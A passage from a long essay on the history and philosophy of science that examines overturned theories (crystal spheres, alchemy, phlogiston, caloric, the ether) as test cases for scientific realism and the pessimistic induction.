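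Some people did believe in hard spheres. Francisco Vallés, physician to Philip II of Spain, argued in 1587 that either the stars move by themselves and the heavens must be thin and yielding, or spheres carry them and must be harder than adamant, so that nothing can divide them. He chose the second, citing Aristotle and the Book of Job. Brahe knew Vallés's book and attacked this view, which he attributed to many modern philosophers. Grant thinks that it became common only between 1543 and 1588, so Brahe had real opponents, but they did not represent the whole Middle Ages. A pessimist can fairly say that the experts agreed that the spheres existed, but not that they agreed that the spheres were hard.

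### The new star of 1572 and the comet of 1577

Astronomers can measure the distance of a nearby body by a kind of parallax that appears within a single night. We stand on the Earth's surface and not at its centre, so a nearby body looks slightly lower against the stars than it would from the centre. The effect disappears when the body is overhead and is greatest when it is on the horizon. There it equals the angle that the Earth's radius would fill for someone looking back from the body:

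distance (in Earth radii) = 1 ÷ sine of the parallax at the horizon

The Moon, at 60 Earth radii, has a parallax of about 57 arcminutes. A body with a smaller parallax must be further away.

In November 1572 a new star appeared in the constellation Cassiopeia. Cassiopeia never sets in Denmark, so Brahe could measure the star's distance from its neighbours both when it was high overhead and when it was low in the north. If it had been as close as the Moon, it would have shifted by nearly a degree, but he found no shift. This challenged the view of Aristotle's followers that everything from the Moon upwards consists of an unchanging fifth element. It was less of a problem for the spheres, because the star stayed in place until it faded.

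Comets do move, and Aristotle had placed them in the upper air. Brahe concluded that the comet of 1577 had a parallax of no more than about 15 arcminutes, which puts it at least 230 Earth radii away, almost four times as far as the Moon. Ptolemy's figures place that distance inside the shell of Venus.

The comet could have been beyond the Moon without crossing from one sphere into another. The German astronomer Michael Maestlin, later Kepler's teacher, placed it within the sphere of Venus. And if the spheres were fluid, as many believed, a comet could pass through them without breaking them. Brahe did not give up the spheres in 1577, and his first recorded doubts are in letters from January 1587.

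### Rothmann's comet and Brahe's crossing paths

In 1586 Christoph Rothmann, an astronomer in Kassel, sent Brahe a treatise on a comet of the previous year. *Christoph Rothmann's Discourse on the Comet of 1585* (2014) describes the treatise's influence on Brahe as decisive. Rothmann placed the comet in the heavens. He also argued that if the heavens were made of a different substance from air, starlight would bend on entering the air, as light bends on entering water. He detected bending only near the horizon and attributed it to vapours there. He concluded that air fills the universe and that the planets hang in it, whether the Earth moves or the Sun does.

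Rosen credited Rothmann with these ideas, but Goldstein and Barker point out that the French mathematician Jean Pena had published them in 1557, building on a mistaken argument by Gemma Frisius. Rothmann's version does not work either. Starlight bends at every height except directly overhead, though only by about one arcminute halfway up the sky. Rothmann was right that there are no spheres, but wrong that air fills the space between the planets.

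Brahe's own planetary system also gave him a reason to reject the spheres. In it, Mars circles the Sun at about one and a half times the distance between the Sun and the Earth. When Mars is opposite the Sun in our sky, it is closer to us than the Sun is, so its path crosses the Sun's. The two bodies never collide, because Mars always keeps its distance from the Sun, but hard spheres carrying them would. Goldstein and Barker argue that Brahe had to resolve this before he could adopt the system. He did so by rejecting the spheres, and published his conclusion in 1588 in a book on the comet of 1577.

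Brahe also believed that his measurements supported the crossing paths. In Ptolemy's system, Mars is always further away than the Sun, so a parallax for Mars larger than the Sun's would have refuted Ptolemy. Brahe looked for one in 1582 and 1583 and later announced that he had found it. He cannot have detected it, because the parallax of Mars is never more than 23 arcseconds, about a tenth of the 4 arcminutes to which his planetary positions were normally reliable, according to Kuhn in *Assimilation of Copernican Astronomy*. The comet's distance was sound evidence, but two of the other considerations that led to the right conclusion about the spheres were mistakes.

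### What the spheres contributed to astronomy

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, counts explanations as well as predictions towards a theory's success. The spheres explained a good deal, including why the stars keep their pattern and why the planets never stop. But the predictions came from Ptolemy's circles, which astronomers could use without believing in spheres. In 1622, Brahe's former assistant Longomontanus published a full planetary astronomy with epicycles and no solid spheres. The only numerical result that depended on the spheres, the set of distances, was badly wrong. The spheres therefore do not belong on the list if success means predictive success.

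Some realists would dismiss the example by saying that ancient astronomy was not yet a mature science. Laudan objects that they tend to define a mature science as one whose theories survive in their successors, which makes their claim that mature theories survive true by definition. The reply from geometry is better because anyone can check which assumptions were used in a calculation.

But as Laudan also points out, if successful tests support only some parts of a theory, its central claims about what exists may have no support. An astronomer in 1500 who thought that every correct prediction of Mars's position confirmed the spheres would have been wrong. Materialists need to avoid the same mistake, because correct predictions of brain activity do not count against a property dualist who thinks that mental properties have no effect on matter.

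### What moves the planets?

Without the spheres, astronomers had no accepted explanation of why the planets move. Brahe suggested that God had given the planets knowledge of their paths. Francesco Patrizi thought they moved themselves, like fish in water, and Giordano Bruno described them as large animals with souls. The philosopher Daniel Cramer kept the immaterial intelligences that were thought to turn the spheres, but had them move the planets directly.

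In 1609, Kepler proposed that a physical force from the Sun, similar to magnetism, pushes the planets around. He thought this made intelligences unnecessary, but he still believed in souls of a simpler kind. Descartes then brought back the idea that something carries the planets, in his case vortices, but none of these proposals lasted.

Newton's *Principia* appeared in 1687, 99 years after Brahe's book. Aristotle had assumed that a planet needs something to keep it moving. In Newton's physics, a planet keeps moving unless a force acts on it, and gravity is needed only to bend its path. His theory did not require spheres, or minds to steer the planets.

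## Alchemy, phlogiston and the chemical elements

Newton, whose physics made the celestial spheres unnecessary, also spent some thirty years on alchemical experiments, many of them aimed at making gold. Boyle, Locke and Leibniz shared his interest, and according to Newman's *The Problem of Alchemy* (2015), Europe's best chemists did not begin to abandon gold-making in large numbers until the 1720s. Chemists went on to explain burning by phlogiston, an idea derived from one of the ingredients alchemists thought metals contained, but most had given that up too by 1800.

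### Why gold-making seemed possible

Medieval Arabic writers taught that metals form underground from two ingredients, Mercury and Sulphur. These were "principles", ingredients that give a body its properties, rather than the ordinary substances of the same names. Mercury made a metal able to melt and flow, and Sulphur made it solid and combustible. Gold contained both, pure and in the right proportion, while the base metals had the wrong proportion or too many impurities. If metals differ only in this way, someone who could purify the ingredients and adjust the proportions should be able to turn lead into gold. In the sixteenth century the Swiss physician Paracelsus added a third principle, Salt.

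There was evidence for this. Any molten metal looks like mercury, and many ores smell of burning sulphur when roasted. Lead ore often contains silver, and silver ore often contains gold, so it was reasonable to wonder whether lead slowly ripens into silver and silver into gold, as The Economist's *Alchemists, ancient and modern* (2011) remarks. Craftsmen also knew how to change a metal's colour. *The Secrets of Alchemy* (Principe, 2013) describes how the vapour of a heated zinc ore turns copper golden by making it into brass. Zosimos of Panopolis, who wrote about gold-making in Egypt around 300 AD, may have started from such colour changes and looked for similar processes that would change the metal itself.

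But even if the theory that metals consist of Mercury and Sulphur were true, it would not follow that anyone could convert one metal into another. The Persian philosopher Avicenna accepted the theory in the eleventh century but denied that alchemists could do so. He thought they produced only good imitations. European scholars argued about whether transmutation was possible for the next six hundred years. The belief that alchemists could make gold is therefore a poor example of an overturned consensus, although the theory of metals behind it is a better one.

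### George Starkey's laboratory

In the mid-twentieth century, most historians thought of alchemy as fraud or mysticism. Herbert Butterfield wrote that its historians were themselves "tinctured with the kind of lunacy they set out to describe". William Newman and Lawrence Principe did more than anyone else to change this opinion, by decoding alchemists' recipes and trying them out. The alchemists had deliberately disguised their language. Smithsonian magazine's *Alchemy May Not Have Been the Pseudoscience We All Thought It Was* gives the example of a "cold dragon" that creeps in and out of caves, which meant saltpetre, a substance that forms on cave walls and tastes cool.

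Their best evidence comes from George Starkey, a Harvard graduate from Bermuda who moved to London in 1650 and taught Boyle chemistry. Starkey published obscure allegories under the name Eirenaeus Philalethes, but he wrote his laboratory notebooks plainly. According to a review of Newman and Principe's book on the notebooks in American Scientist (2003), Starkey followed a familiar method of reading the existing literature, making a conjecture, testing it and drawing a conclusion. He believed God had revealed some of his ideas to him, but he tested those too, and not all of them worked.

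One of his main aims was "philosophical mercury", an ingredient of the philosophers' stone, which was supposed to turn base metals into gold. Newton wrote out one of Starkey's recipes in the 1670s, and the manuscript survives as *Isaac Newton's copy of the Preparation of the [Sophick] Mercury*. Without the code names, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Use iron to extract metallic antimony from its ore. If the antimony cools slowly under a layer of slag, a star-shaped pattern of crystals appears on it.
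2. Combine one part of this antimony with two parts of silver.
3. Grind the alloy with mercury while warm, and wash out the black dirt with vinegar and sea salt.
4. Distil the mercury, which leaves the silver behind.
5. Repeat the last two steps with fresh alloy, seven to ten times in all.

The recipe also includes tests of quality. For example, properly prepared mercury should distil completely and leave nothing in the flask.

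Principe spent weeks following Starkey's instructions. He mixed the prepared mercury with gold, sealed the buttery lump in a flask and buried the flask in hot sand. One morning he found that the lump had grown into a glittering tree with branches like coral. Alchemists expected gold to grow from a seed of gold, as wheat grows from grain, so they would have taken the tree as a sign that they were close to success. The effect is real, and anyone with enough patience can reproduce it. But only the shape grows. The tree contains no more gold than the experimenter put in, so an alchemist had to weigh the gold to find out whether he had made any.

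Starkey had learned from the Flemish chemist Joan Baptista van Helmont that weight is always conserved. Newman and Principe suggest that the practice of weighing everything before and after a reaction passed from Van Helmont to Starkey, then to Wilhelm Homberg in Paris, and then to Antoine Lavoisier, who used it to argue against the phlogiston theory.

Starkey never made gold, but he and his readers learned a good deal about metals, alloys and methods of purification. Newton also drew on this chemistry in his optics. Boyle had used the unusual word "redintegration" for putting substances back together after taking them apart, and Newton used the same word in 1669 when he lectured on recombining the colours of a prism into white light. Newton's chemical experiments also seem unlikely to have been a religious exercise. He mentions God only once in the 452 pages of his two laboratory notebooks,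 in a passage copied from Starkey that mocks less skilful chemists.

### How gold-making lost its good name

Principe (2015), in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, looked for a theory or experiment that could have ended attempts to make gold around 1720, and found none. The standard objections had hardly changed since the thirteenth century. The newer view that all bodies consist of particles of the same matter had made transmutation seem more likely, because it implied that anything might be turned into anything else.

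Principe's explanation is mostly about reputation. The Academy of Sciences in Paris, founded in 1666, gave chemistry its first secure official home. But the public associated chemists with counterfeiting, fraud and poison, and the minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert forbade the academicians to work on astrological prediction or the philosophers' stone. Some of the chemists ignored the ban. Homberg, the Academy's chief chemist from 1691 to 1715, worked with philosophical mercury for years and reported that he had turned some of it into gold.

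This embarrassed the Academy's secretary, Bernard de Fontenelle, who wrote in Homberg's official obituary that Homberg had been too capable to hope for the philosophers' stone. But four years earlier, Homberg had published an account of his attempt to turn mercury into silver with an oil distilled from human excrement.

In April 1722 Homberg's former student Étienne-François Geoffroy read a paper on frauds at one of the Academy's public meetings. He described crucibles with gold hidden under a false bottom and hollow stirring rods filled with gold. He copied most of the paper from a 1617 book by Michael Maier, who believed in gold-making and wanted to help others avoid cheats. Geoffroy did not say that every transmutation was a fraud, and he owned more than seventy books on the subject, though historians often treat his paper as the end of alchemy. Principe thinks the paper was mainly public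 relations. France's new paper currency had collapsed in 1720 for lack of gold to back it, and the Regent was rumoured to have ordered the Academy's chemists to make some. Fontenelle published the paper in 1724 with his own, much harsher commentary, which used "alchemist" as a term of ridicule.

Principe allows that there were other causes, and he has studied Paris more closely than other places. Some senior Swedish chemists were still working on transmutation in the 1750s. Chemists also had evidence against transmutation, since centuries of trying had produced no method that others could repeat. That was a good reason to give up, but the record of failure was nearly as long in 1680 as in 1720, so it does not explain why chemists changed their minds when they did.

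A critic of materialism might suspect that scientists likewise came to find dualism embarrassing before anyone had refuted it. This suspicion is worth investigating, but confirming it would not settle who is right, because gold-making also became embarrassing and was impossible by any method that chemists had.

### From Sulphur to phlogiston

Chemists kept the idea of a principle after they gave up the search for gold. The German chemist Johann Joachim Becher had attributed burning to a "fatty earth" in combustible things, and early in the eighteenth century Georg Ernst Stahl developed this into the theory of phlogiston. Phlogiston, much like the alchemists' Sulphur, was supposed to be the ingredient that makes things burn. Newman notes that Stahl and other leading chemists of the time held largely the same theories of matter as the alchemists. Stahl himself believed in gold-making until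 about 1720.

The theory explained several processes that look quite different. When a metal is heated in air, it often turns into a dull powder, which chemists called a calx. Heating the powder with charcoal turns it back into metal. Phlogiston chemists could explain both changes, along with ordinary burning:

| What happens | Explanation by phlogiston | Modern explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns | It releases phlogiston into the air | Carbon combines with oxygen |
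| A heated metal turns into a calx | The metal releases phlogiston | The metal combines with oxygen |
| A calx heated with charcoal becomes metal | The calx takes phlogiston from the charcoal | Carbon takes oxygen from the calx |
| A candle goes out in a closed jar | The air can hold no more phlogiston | Too little oxygen is left |

Stahl was right that these are all changes of one kind and that the third row reverses the second, but he was wrong about which way the material moves. His theory also explained why metals resemble one another more than their calces do. In his view, metals are all shiny and easy to bend or hammer because they all contain phlogiston.

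A metal should become lighter when it loses phlogiston, but it becomes heavier. The French physician Jean Rey discussed this in 1630, and Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed in 1772 that it happens with one metal after another. Tin gains about 27% in weight when it turns completely into calx. A few chemists replied that phlogiston makes bodies lighter. Others thought, more sensibly, that phlogiston weighs very little and that something heavier joins the metal as the phlogiston leaves. The gain in weight was therefore a difficulty for the theory but did not refute it.

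### Priestley's successes

The English clergyman Joseph Priestley made some of the century's most important discoveries about gases while using the phlogiston theory. In August 1774 he focused sunlight on the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned with a remarkably strong flame. The next year he found that a mouse survived in it about twice as long as he expected it to in the same amount of ordinary air. He called the gas, which we now call oxygen, "dephlogisticated air". He reasoned that burning releases phlogiston, so air that contains none can take up more of it and will support burning for longer.

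Priestley also made a successful novel prediction. Metals dissolving in acid often give off an inflammable gas, now called hydrogen, and several chemists thought that this gas was phlogiston escaping from the metal. If so, a calx should absorb it and become metal again. In the early 1780s Priestley put a calx of lead in a vessel of the gas over water and heated the calx with a burning lens. The gas disappeared, the water rose to take its place, and the calx turned into lead.

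This case is more troubling for realists than the crystal spheres, which contributed nothing to the predictions of planetary positions. A selective realist can reply that Priestley needed only the true assumption that hydrogen does the same job as charcoal. But he expected this because he thought hydrogen had come out of the metal, when it actually comes from the acid solution. The part of the theory that survives is enough to derive the result, but a chemist who believed only that part would have had much less reason to try the experiment.

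### Lavoisier's experiments

Lavoisier found in 1772 that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and he suspected that they take something from the air. Boyle had thought that heated metals gain weight from particles of fire passing through the glass. Lavoisier tested this in 1774 by heating tin in a sealed vessel, and the total weight of the vessel and its contents did not change. When he opened it, air rushed in and added about as much weight as the tin had gained, which showed that the tin had taken up part of the air inside.

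His *Elements of Chemistry* (1789) describes a fuller experiment with mercury:

1. He heated four ounces of mercury for twelve days in contact with about 50 cubic inches of air. Red calx formed on the surface, and the air shrank to 42 or 43 cubic inches. What was left put out candles and suffocated animals.
2. He collected the calx, which weighed 45 grains, and heated it more strongly. It yielded 41.5 grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of Priestley's gas.
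3. He added this gas to the air left over from the first step and obtained something very like ordinary air.

The missing 3.5 grains are the weight of the gas. By these figures, mercury gains 8.4% in weight when it turns into calx, compared with the modern value of 8.0%. The second step was also hard to explain with the phlogiston theory, because the calx became metal again without any charcoal to supply phlogiston.

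Lavoisier had no good explanation for the hydrogen that metals give off in acid until Henry Cavendish showed in the early 1780s that burning hydrogen produces water. Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and he and Jean-Baptiste Meusnier then obtained hydrogen by passing steam over hot iron. The composition of water also explained Priestley's experiment with lead. The hydrogen had taken oxygen from the calx and formed water, which Priestley had not noticed because his vessel stood over water.

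The same book contains a table of 33 "simple substances". Lavoisier counted a substance as an element if chemists had not yet been able to break it down, so he expected corrections. Twenty-three are still elements, including oxygen, hydrogen, sulphur and 17 metals. Five, such as lime and magnesia, turned out to be compounds of oxygen with other elements. Three were "radicals" that nobody had yet isolated from their acids. The other two were light and caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. The table listed gold, mercury and sulphur as separate elements, so nobody could make gold by combining mercury and sulphur.

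Lavoisier was also wrong about acids. He thought they all contain oxygen, whose name means "acid-former", but Humphry Davy showed by 1810 that hydrochloric acid contains none. A pessimist can reasonably add this to the list of errors. The error only slightly weakened the explanation of burning, though, because that explanation did not depend on what acids contain.

### Was phlogiston dropped too early?

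The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists should have kept phlogiston alongside oxygen for longer, because each theory handled some problems better than the other. Lavoisier could account for the changes in weight, but he could not say why metals resemble one another, and he explained the heat of a fire by caloric, which, like phlogiston, had no detectable weight. Chang thinks chemists preferred Lavoisier's system partly because they had come to care more about what substances consist of than about other questions. In his view, further work on phlogiston might have led sooner to the idea of chemical energy, or to electrons. A metal does give up electrons when it turns into a calx, and the mobile electrons in metals make them shiny.

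Geoffrey Blumenthal and James Ladyman examined the chemistry of 1766 to 1791 in two papers published in 2017 and 2018, and concluded that the evidence did favour Lavoisier. Phlogiston chemists kept changing the theory to deal with new results, which led to many versions that contradicted one another, none of which worked well. Richard Kirwan, one of the theory's leading defenders, gave it up in 1791. Phlogiston's resemblance to electrons is also easier to see now than it would have been then. A burning metal gives up electrons to oxygen, so a chemist who had kept phlogiston would still have needed Lavoisier's gas. Physicists discovered electrons in 1897 through experiments with electric currents in nearly empty glass tubes.

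Chang's counterfactual claim is hard to test, though he has a point about metals. Why they resemble one another was a real question, and chemists stopped asking it for a long time because their new theory could not answer it. But they could have kept asking it without believing in phlogiston, and Lavoisier had the better theory of burning by 1790.

### Elements that do change

Lavoisier's definition left open the possibility that metals were compounds, and in the 1850s several respected chemists again suspected that they were. The photographer and chemist Théodore Tiffereau told the Academy in Paris that he had turned silver into gold in Mexico. The Academy set up a committee, but neither Tiffereau nor anyone else could repeat the result in France. He later suggested that the process needed microbes that were present in Mexico but not in Paris. By the end of the century, chemists generally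 agreed that one element never changes into another.

Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found an exception in Montreal in 1902. They added ammonia to a solution of thorium, a radioactive metal. The thorium settled out, but most of the radioactivity stayed in the liquid, in a substance they named thorium X. Over the following weeks, the thorium X lost half its remaining activity about every four days, while the thorium regained its own at a matching rate. Thorium was evidently producing thorium X all the time, and the two had to be chemically different because ammonia separated them. Soddy later recalled that he had used the word "transmutation" and that Rutherford had begged him not to, in case people took them for alchemists.

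Thorium changes by itself, but in 1919 Rutherford reported that he had broken up an atom deliberately. He fired alpha particles, which are the nuclei of helium atoms, into nitrogen and detected hydrogen nuclei coming out. Patrick Blackett photographed the process in 1925 and showed that the nitrogen becomes oxygen. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons. It absorbs the two in the alpha particle and ejects one, which leaves eight, the number in an oxygen nucleus.

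A gold nucleus has 79 protons, lead 82 and bismuth 83, so physicists can make gold by removing three protons from lead or four from bismuth. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues in California made it from bismuth around 1980 by hitting the metal with fast carbon and neon nuclei. *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN = 5.02 TeV* (ALICE Collaboration, 2024; journal version 2025) reports that lead nuclei lose three protons at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The collider sends beams of lead nuclei towards each other at almost the speed of light. When two nuclei pass close by without touching, the electric field of one acts on the other like a burst of high-energy light and can knock out protons and neutrons. Instruments 112.5 metres from the crossing point detected these particles.

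Because the physicists could not identify the gold itself, they counted the events in which a nucleus lost three protons and at least one neutron, and used a model of the process to infer that the remaining nucleus was gold. The probability of such an event, expressed as the target area a nucleus presents, was 6.8 ± 2.2 barns (a barn is a unit of area used in nuclear physics). The figure for actual collisions between the nuclei is 7.67 barns, so the collider produces gold nearly as often as it produces the collisions it was built for.

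The quantities are still tiny. The ALICE Collaboration estimates that the collider made about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ grams of gold between 2015 and 2018, or roughly 90 billion atoms. A five-gram ring would take about 170 billion times as much. Most of the gold is unstable, and many of the nuclei break up when they hit equipment along the beam line.

The alchemists were right that metals are composite, that different metals have the same ingredients, and that changing the amounts can turn one metal into another. But the ingredients are protons, neutrons and electrons, not Mercury and Sulphur, and nobody discovered them by pursuing the alchemists' theory. Starkey's procedures could never have worked. The later chemists were wrong to think that elements never change, but their working rule that no chemical reaction turns one element into another is still reliable. A chemical reaction involves a few electronvolts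 of energy per atom, whereas the protons in the ALICE experiment come mainly from nuclei that have absorbed more than 140 million electronvolts.

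## Heat as a fluid and light as waves in an ether

In the century after Lavoisier listed light and caloric among his elements, physicists got some of their best results by reasoning about caloric, the fluid of heat, and the ether, an invisible medium thought to carry light as air carries sound. Physicists no longer believe in either. But caloric and the ether seem to have had a part in the calculations themselves, whereas astronomers could calculate the position of Mars without mentioning crystal spheres. Realists have worked harder on these two cases than on any others.

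### How caloric explained heat

According to Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, Lavoisier assumed that caloric is an elastic fluid that we can hardly perceive and whose total quantity never changes. Its particles repel one another, but they and the particles of ordinary matter attract one another. On this view, the repulsion makes caloric spread from warm bodies to cold ones and makes a body expand as caloric enters it.

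Caloric also had two states. According to teaching notes from LSE, "sensible" caloric affects a thermometer, while "latent" caloric takes up room without affecting one. This explained why melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer. It also explained why air heats up when compressed, as in a bicycle pump. Compression was thought to force caloric from the latent state into the sensible one.

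### Laplace and the speed of sound

Newton had worked out how fast sound should travel from the pressure and density of air:

speed = √(pressure ÷ density)

At 6 °C this gives 282.42 metres per second. Members of the French Academy had measured the speed in 1738 and got 337.18, so Newton's figure was about a sixth too low. Newton knew of the discrepancy, but neither he nor anyone else had explained it successfully.

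Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, offered an explanation in December 1816. A sound wave squeezes the air as it passes. Newton had assumed that squeezed air pushes back harder only because it is denser. Laplace added that squeezing releases latent caloric, which warms the air and makes it push back harder still. The vibrations are so fast that the heat has no time to escape. The air is therefore stiffer than Newton thought, and sound travels faster through it. The corrected formula is:

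speed = √(γ × pressure ÷ density)

Here γ is the heat needed to warm a given mass of air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume.

Laplace calculated γ from experiments on heat by François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard. They had cooled equal volumes of air, one at ordinary pressure and one at 1.36 times that pressure, and found that the compressed air gave up 1.24 times as much heat. Laplace divided 0.36 by 0.24 and got 1.5. His corrected speed was 345.45 metres per second, within 2.5% of the measured one. (His own numbers give 345.9.) He also calculated γ from the measured speed, got 1.4254, and suggested that this method might be more accurate. The modern value is 1.40, so he was right.

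The speed of sound was already known, so Laplace was not predicting an unknown result. But he could not have adjusted the size of the correction to fit, because it came from measurements unrelated to sound. Physicists still use his formula, but they no longer explain it with latent caloric. They now say that compressing air does work on it and speeds up its molecules.

### Rumford, Carnot and Joule

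Friction was harder for the caloric theory to explain. In 1798 Count Rumford, who supervised the making of cannon in Munich, reported that a blunt borer turning against the metal could boil a tank of water in two and a half hours. The supply of heat seemed to have no limit, which is strange if heat is a fluid stored in the metal. Defenders of caloric replied that the borer ground latent caloric out of the metal, and that the shavings could hold less of it than the solid metal. Rumford had compared the heat capacity of the shavings and the solid metal and found no difference.

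The caloric theory remained in use after Rumford's experiment and Humphry Davy's with rubbed ice in 1799, although the usual story, as told in Mendoza's *A Sketch for a History of Early Thermodynamics*, is that they destroyed its basis. Laplace's paper came 18 years after Rumford's, and Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines on caloric in 1824.

Carnot thought that an engine does work because caloric falls from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, as water falls through a mill. He concluded that the best possible engine's output depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether it uses steam, air or anything else. His proof starts with an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to lift caloric from the condenser to the boiler. A better engine could drive the ideal one backwards and return all the caloric to the boiler, with work left over. That would be perpetual motion,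 so no better engine is possible.

The proof assumes that all the caloric that leaves the boiler reaches the condenser. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s were evidence against this. He used falling weights to turn a paddle wheel in water and measured how much the water warmed. His best-known result was that a 772-pound weight falling one foot warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit (the modern figure is 778 pounds). Joule concluded that work turns into heat and heat into work, so an engine must use up some of the heat it takes in.

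William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was convinced by Carnot and so, as Mendoza relates, found Joule's results hard to accept. By about 1850, he and Rudolf Clausius had reconciled Carnot's theory with Joule's results. They accepted that heat and work are interchangeable and kept Carnot's conclusion about temperatures, but based it on a new premise. Kelvin's version of the premise was that no engine can keep doing work just by drawing heat from a single body.

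### Which assumptions did the work?

Selective realists think the false parts of such theories did not produce their successes. In 1993, Philip Kitcher distinguished working posits, which scientists use in their explanations, from presuppositional posits, which apparently have to exist for the explanations to be true. Stathis Psillos similarly distinguished claims that contribute to a success from idle claims. According to PhilArchive's summary of his 1994 study, he argued that the laws of heat measurement, the law for gases that neither gain nor lose heat, and Carnot's theory did not depend on the assumption that heat is a material substance.

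To calculate the speed of sound, Laplace assumed that compression warms air and that the heat does not escape during a vibration. He also needed a value for γ, the ratio of air's specific heats. Someone who believed that heat is motion could have accepted all of this and calculated the same speed.

Hasok Chang disagreed in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003), arguing that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes. A physicist in 1816, for example, would have explained the warming of compressed air by latent caloric. Laplace later used the repulsion between caloric particles in his theory of gases. Lecture notes from NYU explain that in 1821 he derived the pressure of a gas from the repulsion between molecules that carry caloric, and made it proportional to the square of the density times the square of the caloric in each molecule.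 The Victorian scholar William Whewell commented that this hypothesis depended entirely on heat being material and was inconsistent with any theory of vibrations. The newsletter *Age of Invention Counting Caloric* suggests that Carnot, too, may have reached many of his conclusions because he thought of heat as matter.

Chang is right about how these physicists reasoned, but it does not follow that their successes are evidence for a fluid. A false picture can suggest a true assumption. If experimenters then confirm that assumption on its own, as they did when they measured how much air warms when compressed, the assumption's success gives the picture no further support.

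Scholars also dispute how firmly the chemists of the time believed in the fluid. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical scholarship are enough to settle what Joseph Black and Lavoisier said about it. That would help show whether they were as cautious as some realists suggest, but not what their calculations needed.

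### A test for claims that deserve no credit

In 1999, Psillos proposed a test for whether a claim is essential to a prediction. The claim is essential if the prediction does not follow from the other assumptions alone, and if no other available claim could replace it without being contrived for the purpose.

Timothy Lyons objected in 2006 that the second condition is irrelevant, because the availability of a rival claim has no bearing on whether scientists used this one. He also found the condition too vague to apply, since Psillos did not specify when the rival has to be available. Lyons thought that realists should give credit to every claim that scientists actually used to derive a prediction. This would make realism much harder to defend, because scientists have used many false claims.

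Peter Vickers and Mario Alai replaced the disputed condition with the rule behind Alai's demigods example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule is that a claim earns no credit if it helps only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough.

Carnot's proof is a harder case because he did use the false premise that caloric is never lost. Suppose an engine draws heat from only one body and keeps running. If caloric is never lost, the engine has to give the heat back, so any work it does comes from nothing. Carnot's premises therefore imply Kelvin's principle, that no such engine is possible. This principle is true and is all the proof requires. By Vickers and Alai's test, Carnot's success does not support the conservation of caloric.

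The test works here, but only in hindsight. Nobody in 1824 identified the weaker claim, and Kelvin stated it only after Joule's results forced him to look for a replacement. Vickers accepts a limitation of this kind. He distinguishes answering the pessimist, which requires only showing that the false assumptions were unnecessary, from telling people what to believe. Florian Boge and Dana Tulodziecki have since offered further counterexamples that they say the test cannot handle, including the theory that bad air causes disease.

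### A bright spot in the middle of a shadow

Brush, in *The Wave Theory of Heat*, describes a stage between about 1830 and 1850 when many physicists took heat to be vibrations of an ether. This view came after the caloric theory and before the modern view that heat is the motion of molecules. These physicists had been studying radiant heat, the kind we feel from a fire across a room, and it behaved much like light. By then most of them believed that light was a wave in an ether.

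The wave theory had won a success in Paris in 1818. Augustin-Jean Fresnel had entered an essay on it for an Academy prize. One of the judges, Siméon-Denis Poisson, did not believe in light waves, and he worked out that if light is a wave, there should be a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc, which he thought absurd. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the waves that bend round the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. François Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot. Laudan remarks that this counts as an empirical success if anything does.

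The prediction is novel enough to satisfy any realist, because the judge who derived it expected it to fail. Fresnel thought the waves were movements of the particles of a material ether. But a physicist can do the calculation without deciding what is waving, using only the wavelength, the distances and the rule that waves add up when they are in step and cancel when they are not.

### Fresnel's equations for reflected light

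A few years later Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. The answer depends on two angles, both measured from a line at right angles to the surface. The light arrives at angle *i* and continues inside the glass at angle *r*. It also depends on the direction in which the light vibrates. Imagine a flat sheet that contains both the incoming and the reflected ray. Leaving aside plus and minus signs, the height of the reflected wave as a fraction of the incoming one is:

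- sin(*i* − *r*) ÷ sin(*i* + *r*) for light that vibrates at right angles to the sheet
- tan(*i* − *r*) ÷ tan(*i* + *r*) for light that vibrates within the sheet

Brightness is proportional to the square of the wave's height. When light strikes ordinary glass at 45°, *r* is about 28°, so the glass reflects 9.2% of the light that vibrates across the sheet and only 0.8% of the light that vibrates within it. At about 56° the two angles add up to 90°, so the tangent of their sum is infinite and the glass reflects none of the light that vibrates within the sheet. Photographers use this effect when they remove reflections from a shop window with a polarising filter.

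Fresnel derived the equations by assuming that no energy disappears at the surface and that the ether's sideways motion is the same on both sides. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell concluded that light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields, and in 1875 Hendrik Lorentz derived Fresnel's equations from Maxwell's theory. He got the same sines and tangents, but the varying quantity was now the strength of an electric field instead of the movement of an ether particle.

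### Michelson and Morley look for the ether

Maxwell still believed in an ether, and according to Laudan he considered it better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. If the ether fills space, the Earth must move through it at about 30 kilometres per second as the planet orbits the Sun. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion in Cleveland, Ohio.

They split a beam of light in two and sent the halves back and forth along paths at right angles. Light should take slightly longer to travel out and back along the direction of the Earth's motion than across it, just as a swimmer takes longer to go upstream and back than to cross a river of the same width and return. When the two halves met again they produced a pattern of stripes. If Michelson and Morley turned the apparatus through 90°, the paths would exchange roles and the stripes should move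 by this fraction of the distance between them:

2 × path length ÷ wavelength × (Earth's speed ÷ speed of light)²

The light travelled about 11 metres each way, its wavelength was about 0.55 thousandths of a millimetre, and the squared ratio of the Earth's orbital speed to the speed of light is one part in a hundred million. The expected shift was therefore 0.4 of a stripe. Michelson and Morley found that the actual shift was certainly less than 0.02 of a stripe and probably less than 0.01.

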